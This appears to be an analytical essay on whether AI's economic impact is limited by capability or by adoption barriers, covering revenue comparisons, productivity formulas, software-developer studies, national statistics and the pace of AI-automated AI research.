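Immigrants don't always integrate immediately either. Byrnes's comparison works much better for a programmer than for a surgeon, who usually can't operate in a new country until the authorities there recognise her training. That can take years, even though she is as skilled as she was before she moved. Similarly, a perfect AI therapist would still be illegal in Illinois, and a perfect driverless crane still couldn't work on the East Coast docks under the current contract.

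Such rules cover only part of the economy. A marketing agency doesn't need a licence to make slide decks with AI, so if it uses AI for only a few of them, the law isn't the reason. The reply refutes the claim that a capable system would spread everywhere at once, but it doesn't answer Patel's argument as it applies to much ordinary office work.

Amodei's own reply is that companies take time to approve a new product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is as easy to set up at a large company as at a start-up, yet he said that start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, and leaders have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. The product and the job are the same in both places, so missing capability can't explain the difference.

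Amodei sells Claude Code and gave no figures for the delay, but he also admitted things that don't help him sell it, including that AI had not reached AGI and that models' unreliable use of computer screens was holding back deployment. By his account, the delay lasts months, far less than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

oliviahelens argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about what they are adopting. That is too strong, because firms would also be slow to adopt a tool that didn't work. Slow adoption is evidence of both possibilities, and the question is how to tell them apart.

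### The revenue gap, a year later

Patel tries to use AI developers' revenue to judge whether slow adoption is a sign of missing capability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argues that firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025, he wrote that developers' revenue was about 10,000 times too low.

Even then, the gap was less than 10,000-fold. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, a gap that large would put AI companies' revenue at $3 billion a year. Anthropic alone had revenue at an annual rate of about $10 billion by the start of 2026, according to Amodei.

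The gap has since narrowed a lot. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion. The table repeats Patel's comparison with these figures. It uses $30 trillion for knowledge workers' wages and, in one row, the $50 trillion that Patel later gave for everyone's wages. The last row assumes that all AI developers together earn three times as much as Anthropic.

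| Revenue compared with wages | Revenue per year | Wages per year | Wages divided by revenue | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate, December 2025 | $3 billion (implied) | $30 trillion | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, start of 2026 | $10 billion | $30 trillion | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | $30 trillion | 441 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, against all wages | $68 billion | $50 trillion | 735 | 2.9 |
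| All developers (assumed) | $204 billion | $30 trillion | 147 | 2.2 |

A factor of 147 is still enormous, so Patel's basic observation survives. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because AI may charge much less than a person for the same work:

*revenue = wages × share of the work that AI does × AI's price as a share of the wage*

Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion is about 0.23% of the $30 trillion that knowledge workers earn. If AI costs half as much as a person for the same work, Anthropic's models do about 0.45% of the world's knowledge work. If it costs 5% as much, they do 4.5%, and at 1% they do 23%. Patel himself expects fierce competition between developers, which should keep prices low. At 5% of the wage, even AI that did all knowledge work would bring in only $1.5 trillion.

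The speed of the change is difficult for both sides to explain. Revenue that grows twelvefold in a year is hard to reconcile with barriers that take decades to overcome. Patel predicted that developers would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning on the job. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic alone would pass $200 billion a year by mid-2027. If that happened without much progress on learning on the job, the capability Patel considers essential would have mattered less than he thought.

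It may well not happen. Anthropic's growth was already slowing sharply, down from 144% in the previous quarter. If the growth rate halved every quarter, revenue would level off at about $105 billion a year.

These calculations cannot show what caused the gap. Anthropic released better models in the same year that its customers worked through approvals and reorganised their work, and both changes would have raised its revenue.

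### Same job, different use

If capability alone determined adoption, people who do the same task would mostly make the same choice about using AI. They don't, and Bick and colleagues call this "shallow" adoption. Workers have access to broadly similar tools, since anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Some employers pay for better tools and others forbid them altogether, but unequal access is also a barrier separate from capability.

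Bick and colleagues also looked at where AI use differs from what the exposure scores predict. Clerical workers may use AI less than predicted because they have modest technical skills or because of privacy and compliance rules. Occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to give workers a lot of freedom in how they work, so those workers may face fewer obstacles and have more reason to get extra work done. These explanations are untested, and some of the mismatch may come from scores that measure AI's abilities badly.

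Patel has a reasonable answer to this. Two biologists who both "examine slides" may need to make different judgements, and a model may handle one laboratory's slides well and the other's badly. A survey that only lists tasks would miss this variation in capability. This probably explains some of the difference, but it is a less plausible explanation for routine emails.

In a clearer case, most ChatGPT users didn't use the reasoning models of 2025 until the software began choosing models for them. Missing capability can't explain the delay, and neither can regulation or old databases.

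Still, non-use by colleagues can account for only a small part of the revenue gap. Suppose that AI costs 5% of the wage and that 40% of knowledge workers use Anthropic's models, which is generous to Anthropic. For the models to do 4.5% of all knowledge work, they must do about 11% of those users' work. The 441-fold gap then splits into three parts:

*441 ≈ 20 (low price) × 2.5 (people who don't use it) × 9 (work that users don't give it)*

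If every non-user copied a colleague who uses AI, revenue would rise 2.5 times, to $170 billion. Patel's argument is most convincing for the larger, ninefold factor, because people who already use AI every day have overcome most of the obstacles to trying it. But they may also withhold work from AI because their employer insists on checking everything or won't connect the model to its records. The split between the two factors depends heavily on the assumed price, so only the general pattern deserves any weight.

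### What would separate the two views?

The two camps agree more about AI's current capabilities than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI is less capable than tests imply. Second Thoughts cites their example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, a result that shows little about whether it can practise law. The camps disagree mainly about what happens once a system can do the job.

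Patel expects such a system to spread very quickly. Second Thoughts describes how this could happen even if most firms resisted. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt the system first and outcompete the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the old obstacles to slow its spread anyway. Amodei, whose view is in between, thinks AI companies' revenue might reach trillions of dollars one or two years after the capability arrives, or conceivably five.

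The table gives simplified versions of the two main views, each treating its own explanation as the main limit.

| Event or observation | If capability is the main limit | If barriers are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns on the job as well as a person | Use jumps within months in almost all office work | Use jumps where workers can decide for themselves and climbs slowly elsewhere |
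| A model scores higher on benchmarks but can't learn on the job | Use changes little | Use keeps rising at about the same pace as before |
| Developers release no new models for several years | Use soon levels off | Use keeps rising for years |
| AI has long been good at a task | Nearly everyone who does the task uses AI | Many people still don't |

The row without new models is based on a thought experiment by Mowshowitz, who asks what Patel would expect if no new frontier models ever appeared. Mowshowitz predicts that, given ten years to adapt to the systems of early 2026, people would automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar computer work. If that is right, barriers were holding back a great deal of existing capability. Researchers could approximate the experiment by tracking how many workers use AI for tasks that models already did well in 2024, such as summarising a document.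 Better models would add little there, so any further rise in use would come mostly from falling barriers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the dispute is unlikely to be settled step by step, because current adoption and productivity figures fit both views. It may not be settled until systems are far more capable than today's. This is a fair criticism of aggregate figures such as revenue or the share of firms using AI, but comparing workers who face different barriers to adoption could reveal more.

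The most useful comparison would follow people who do the same task and have access to the same models, before and after a major release. One group could be self-employed bookkeepers, and the other could be bookkeepers at hospitals where several departments have to approve new software. Suppose 40% of the first group and 20% of the second use AI to reconcile accounts, and a new model then makes far fewer mistakes. If use rises to 80% and 70% within six months, missing capability was holding back both groups. If it rises to 80% and 25%, the hospitals had barriers that a better model didn't remove.

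The test is whether AI use rises among the hospital bookkeepers, because both views predict a jump among the self-employed. The hospital bookkeepers might also use AI more because the new model needed less checking, which would mean that vertical progress had removed a barrier. Patel could fairly count that in his favour, since his argument implies that capable systems overcome most barriers by themselves. Researchers could make this comparison with a survey like that of Bick and colleagues if they also asked workers whether they needed permission to use AI.

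## What does each kind of acceleration do to productivity?

More capable AI saves more on each task it does, and wider adoption spreads that saving over more of the economy. While the changes are small, the two multiply, so doubling either one doubles the productivity gain. Larger gains in capability are limited by the parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up. This already happens in programming, where developers who adopt AI write many times more code but release only about 30% more software.

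### Adding up the savings

Economists usually add up savings like these with Hulten's theorem. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) gives it in this form:

*growth in total factor productivity = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity growth)*

If an industry with sales worth 5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, total factor productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.5%. Industries' sales add up to more than 100% of GDP because industries sell to each other, so cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper.

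The best-known use of this rule for AI is by the MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu applied it to tasks instead of industries and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The estimate has three inputs:

*20% of tasks that AI could help with × 23% of those worth automating × 14.4% of their cost saved = 0.66%*

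The first and last inputs mainly reflect capability, and the middle one mainly reflects adoption. All three are now out of date. The 23% comes from the MIT study of computer vision, which priced custom-built systems and didn't cover language models. The 14.4% comes from two early experiments, on writing and customer support, in which AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the saving as a share of total costs is smaller.

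The 27% saving is also hard to reconcile with the 20% share of tasks exposed to AI. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exposure ratings behind such estimates count a task only if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. Acemoglu could reply that experiments measure actual savings and ratings only potential ones, but that defence gets weaker as the models improve.

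The table varies one input at a time. The larger saving is 54% of labour costs, close to the minimum in the ratings, instead of 27%.

| Case | Tasks AI could help with | Share of those it is used for | Cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Wider adoption | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.44% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.32% |
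| Both | 20% | 50% | 28.8% | 2.88% |
| Both, and twice as many tasks | 40% | 50% | 28.8% | 5.76% |

The figure in the last row is almost nine times Acemoglu's estimate, and none of its inputs looks outlandish in late 2026, but it still amounts to less than 0.6% a year. This formula would produce explosive growth only if AI did most of the economy's tasks, rather than just doing its current ones better.

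Economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, used the same method but assumed that AI could affect roughly 30% of tasks, that 20% of those would be automated, and that automation would save 30% on each. That gives a productivity gain of 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18% a year. They assume slightly lower adoption than Acemoglu does, so their estimate is higher only because they are more optimistic about what AI can do.

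#### Newer estimates

Most later estimates are higher than Acemoglu's, though they don't all measure the same thing. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. A 2025 OECD estimate is that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour in countries with many jobs exposed to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is much closer to Acemoglu's, with productivity and GDP only 1.5% higher by 2035.

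Output per hour normally rises by more than total factor productivity, because firms also give each worker more equipment and software. In Bontadini and colleagues' comparison, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year for total factor productivity becomes about 0.12 points for labour productivity. This is a reason not to rank all these estimates together.

A more basic objection is that Acemoglu's method leaves out research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important channels. If AI lets scientists make discoveries faster, productivity could keep growing faster for decades, whereas processing invoices more cheaply raises it only once.

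Bontadini and colleagues try to include this channel by treating AI as an improvement in how firms develop software, designs and other knowledge. They estimate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. But slow steps such as clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up research.

### Bottleneck tasks

An analyst might spend four hours writing a report and four checking its figures with colleagues. If AI writes the report instantly, the analyst can finish two reports in an eight-hour day instead of one. Further improvements in AI's writing can't raise output again, because checking is now the bottleneck task, the step that hasn't sped up and so limits the whole job.

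The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

*output multiple = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

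If AI does half of a job, making it faster at that half can at most double productivity. Productivity rises to 5.3 times its original level if AI does 90% of the job ten times as fast. That wider share could come from a more capable model or from workers handing over tasks that the current one can already do, so the larger gain may not be due to horizontal acceleration alone.

Bottlenecks are also why Hulten's rule works only for small changes. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and AI affects half of that cost. Halving the cost of the AI part saves $25, or 25%. A second halving saves $12.50 out of $75, or 17%, and a third saves $6.25 out of $62.50, or 10%. Each advance in AI is equally large, but it saves a smaller percentage than the last because the AI part makes up less of the remaining cost.

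The analyst's output doubles because the same person writes and checks the reports, and can spend the hours freed from writing on checking. If a second employee does the checking and is already busy all day, instant writing produces no extra finished reports until the firm retrains the writer as a checker or hires another one.

Economists call these steps weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a grid of numbers) very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

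### What happened to programmers

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now seem not to use AI are using it privately.

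They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
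| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. If AI's output became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of their own work. At an elasticity of zero, they would use the two in fixed proportions, as carmakers use car bodies and wheels.

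Better tools increased releases less than they increased the amount of code written. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the first kind of agent raised them by a further 20%. Together that is a 32% gain, which is already the full effect in the table, so the third generation of tools seems to have added almost nothing to releases, even though it lifted the total gain in commits from 140% to 180%. These numbers are rounded and the newest agents have had little time to show an effect, but a bottleneck would produce this pattern.

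Counting releases can understate the benefit, since one release might contain twice as many new features as the last. Counting lines of code can overstate it, because AI may write longer programs than a person would. The true gain is probably above 30% and certainly far below seventeenfold.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the extra software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's App Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and more apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where finding an audience is less of a problem.

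#### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests per engineer that the company accepted into its code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

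Almost nothing changed when the order went out, but the company nearly reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. With controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.5-fold, so AI use may not explain the whole doubling.

The researchers found that pull requests got larger and that more of them contained new features and bug fixes, the opposite of what they would see if people had gamed the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The setting was favourable, though, because there was no limit on how much AI anyone could use, and the researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

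The extra work fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is encouraging, but bad software design can go unnoticed for years.

The company partly got around its bottleneck by giving AI that job too. It is hard to tell from how many changes were undone whether the company removed the bottleneck or just stopped monitoring it.

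#### Better models or more practice?

The two studies disagree on whether productivity gains follow new model releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains tracked the launches of major models, which suggests that capability drives them. The study by He and colleagues found no clearly larger gain after any of three frontier releases, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but it did find a steady gain from accumulated use.

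The company's records don't show which model anyone was using, and staff took up new models some time after launch, so the general rise could easily have hidden a real jump. It's also hard to separate the effects of practice and better models when both increase every month. But the company saw almost no gains in its old code, some of it from 2012, and much larger gains in projects started since 2022. The developers had the same models for both, so capability alone can't explain the difference, and what the model has to work with also matters.

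### Why gains can show up late

Official statistics can make a useful technology look harmful at first. When employees spend months cleaning up data and redesigning their work, they are making a valuable investment, but the statistics mostly count it only as a wage cost. Measured productivity therefore dips and later overshoots, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them work full-time on preparing the firm for AI. The other 90 become 5% more productive in the second year. In the third year, all 100 do their usual work and are 15% more productive than at the start.

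| Year | Measured output | Uncounted investment | Measured growth | Growth with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $0 | – | – |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.45 million | $1.0 million | +5% | +4.5% |
| 3 | $11.5 million | $0 | +22% | +10% |

The official figures understate productivity in the first year and overstate it in the third. People who use the J-curve to discount weak figures should therefore be equally skeptical of a later boom.

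Vertical acceleration could make the dip last longer or make it much smaller. If a new model arrives in the third year and the firm has to redesign everything again, ten people go back to work that isn't counted as output. If AI does most of the redesign and only two people need to help, measured output falls by 2% in the first year instead of 10%.

Baily and colleagues note that the productivity surge from information technology came about fifty years after the basic advances in computing of the 1940s. They expect a noteworthy gain from generative AI, but they warn that earlier digital technology, including older kinds of machine learning, already contributes to today's growth rate and that this contribution may be fading. Generative AI might have to replace it just to keep growth at its current rate.

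Some evidence points to missing investment. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), finds that the quality-adjusted price of AI services is falling in a way that suggests extensive diffusion in the years ahead. Firms' response so far is consistent with too little spending on reorganisation, and with weak links. The draft also describes a gap in the accounts. A firm that rents AI through the cloud often records a running cost, but would record an investment if it bought the equivalent software.

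The J-curve is a bit too convenient as an excuse, since any disappointing year can count as the dip. But it makes a testable prediction that firms which finished reorganising early will pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. If they don't, the hidden investment was probably not worth much.

### What the national figures show

American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first reported 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

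The revised growth rate for the third quarter alone is 4.9%, the highest since 2020. That rate is annualised, meaning it is the growth a full year would bring if every quarter were the same, so productivity actually rose about 1.2% in those three months. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate, 3.6%. The revision of 1.3 points within weeks is as large as the most optimistic of the yearly AI effects above, so one quarter's figure is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

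Over a longer period, growth has improved, but not to anything unusual:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth is strong compared with the 2010s but average for the whole period since 1947. The latest period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so AI can't be responsible for all of the improvement over the 2010s. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the past year.

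Bontadini and colleagues' 2025 paper makes the strongest case that AI is already visible in these numbers. Output per hour grew 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 points faster than from 2012 to 2017, and they estimate that making and using software accounted for half of both the growth and the speed-up. Part of that contribution came from rising productivity in the software industry itself, and part from other industries using more software.

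They argue that AI can affect productivity sooner than steam did because it improves software, which the economy already produces in large amounts. Software is about 4% of GDP in some countries, a share that steam-engine production reached only around 100 years after the technology arrived. Hulten's rule weights an industry's productivity growth by its size relative to the economy, so rapid improvement in an industry that large noticeably raises overall productivity straight away.

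But the estimate is for software in general, including payroll programs as well as chatbots, and most of the years it covers came before ChatGPT. It is good evidence that software matters to recent growth, but much weaker evidence about how much of software's contribution is due to AI.

By contrast, Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo, says in remarks Peck quotes that companies outside the technology industry have had "zero financial payoff" from AI. Companies in the S&P 500 share index, excluding the seven biggest technology firms, have seen no growth in profit margins or revenue per worker.

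Flat margins are weak evidence against a productivity gain, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs and its prices, clients gain and margins don't move. Lower prices can also keep revenue per worker flat even when each worker gets more done. Slok's figures do rule out the popular story that large companies are already getting rich by using AI, but not a gain as small as Hulten's rule predicts, which would be too small to distinguish from everything else that affects a company's revenue.

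### Fast AI, ordinary growth

Most economists expect AI to improve quickly without changing growth much. In a survey published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned academic economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. They described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 and told respondents to judge capability separately from adoption.

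In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an expert five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave a 61% chance that one of these two scenarios would happen. Yet the median forecast in every group was for GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard medium-term forecasts.

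In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected GDP growth of only 3.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. Growth isn't higher partly because economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That decline would take about half a percentage point a year off GDP growth, so the GDP figure understates how fast output per worker would rise.

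Capabilities have moved on since the survey. METR's time horizon has reached about a work week, although at 50% reliability, which is a long way from "almost all" five-day jobs. Economists might now give the rapid scenario more than the 14% they gave it then, but this would hardly change their forecast. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and averages 2.5% overall, it must be about 2.3% in the others. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% then lifts expected growth to only 2.9%. (The survey reports medians, which don't average this neatly, so this is only a rough guide.)

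Karger and colleagues found the same in their own analysis. Experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive.

#### How much do weak links hold back growth?

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) offers a theory that would justify such modest forecasts. In American data, they found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because productivity at that task starts growing at the machine's rate. After 20 years, it is about 80% higher than if a person had kept doing the task. Acemoglu's one-off saving does not include this benefit. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation produced around half of past economic growth,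 as summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

Vertical and horizontal acceleration are also linked, because later advances in capability benefit only the tasks for which firms have adopted AI. A firm that automates a task today also gains from next year's model.

Weak links still hold growth back in their simulations. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) highlights results in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4% is about 0.3% a year, well within the range of estimates based on Hulten's rule.

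Different assumptions give very different answers, however. In Jones's fastest scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. The economy would double in less than six years at 13% growth and in less than three at 30%.

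The dispute is largely about how soon AI can take over the weak links themselves, and programming gives a small early example. At the company that ordered a doubling, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, far sooner than a forecast of slow automation would suggest. But in the app stores, the next weak link was customers' attention, which better code did not increase.

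## Can the frontier race ahead without wide adoption?

The frontier can probably advance a long way while most firms ignore it, at least in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If AI can do AI research, each model helps build a better one, and only a few laboratories have to adopt AI for this to happen. It is much less certain that this would also make AI good at running a hospital or a sales team.

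### A loop inside the laboratory

In the full version of this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI develops its successor without human help. A partial version is already under way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments at AI companies, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

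In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Samuel Hammond makes one of the strongest claims about automating AI research. He thinks several American companies are about to automate the whole process, and after that he expects an advance as big as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. He also suspects that new models will be "private by default", in which case almost nobody outside the laboratories could adopt them.

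Hammond gets a similar pace by extrapolating how often developers release models, though he doubts that daily releases would make sense. Release frequency is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because a developer can release smaller updates more often without advancing any faster.

Cotra (2026) argues more carefully in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

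On this account, capability depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For the overall rate of progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their own work:

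*speed of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase after allowing for other causes of the speed-up, then raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

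The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate, because the last step squares it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The table applies Cotra's method to each figure, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up and leaving out the final adjustment for easy ideas running out.

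| METR's estimate | Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| Highest | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

A laboratory whose staff work 1.4 times as fast is like an ordinary company with good software, but one whose staff work 23 times as fast would finish a year's work in about 16 days.

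#### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

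In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have been late to get the same benefit as OpenAI from training models to reason. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, but its speedup looks much like OpenAI's.

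If so, the speed-up happened once and gives no reason to expect another. The lower figure for all developers together fits this explanation. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, though it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. A second doubling at either company would be much harder to explain this way.

### How much of the research does AI do?

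The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got the number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that kind of task was. AI at least collaborated with people in over 90% of the work, but it did not handle any category entirely on its own.

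An obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution and might have overrated it, although the same bias in February and August wouldn't explain such a steep rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that forecasts of slow progress would need revising if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that threshold, if "leads" counts as "substantially automated".

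OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures effort instead. It reports that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' time for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. But an hour of an agent's time isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, and an agent making no progress adds as much to the total as a useful one.

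OpenAI also says it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

AI seems to be much better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which models rerun the code behind published papers and check the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had all but solved the test fifteen months later. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of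 dollars' worth of computing.

One technique is a small sample, and most published ideas would also do badly against a hand-picked success. Still, the result suggests that inventing methods could become the bottleneck as agents take over the other work. Agents can also practise inventing methods inside a laboratory, because a training method's results are easy to measure.

### Who pays for the computers?

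The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace of progress. Computing power costs money, and much of that money comes from customers.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) describes a flywheel in which revenue buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026 when Todd wrote. Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter equals about 4.7-fold a year, so the eightfold pace may not have lasted.

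However, a developer can earn a lot of revenue without wide adoption. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. About 450,000 customers spending $150,000 a year would match Anthropic's current revenue of $68 billion a year. Few employers would pay that much today, but very heavy use by a small group of programmers could fund frontier development while most other workers did not use AI.

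Investors can also pay for data centres before the revenue arrives. They do so largely because they expect many more customers later, so if adoption fell short of their expectations for long, the money would probably become harder to raise.

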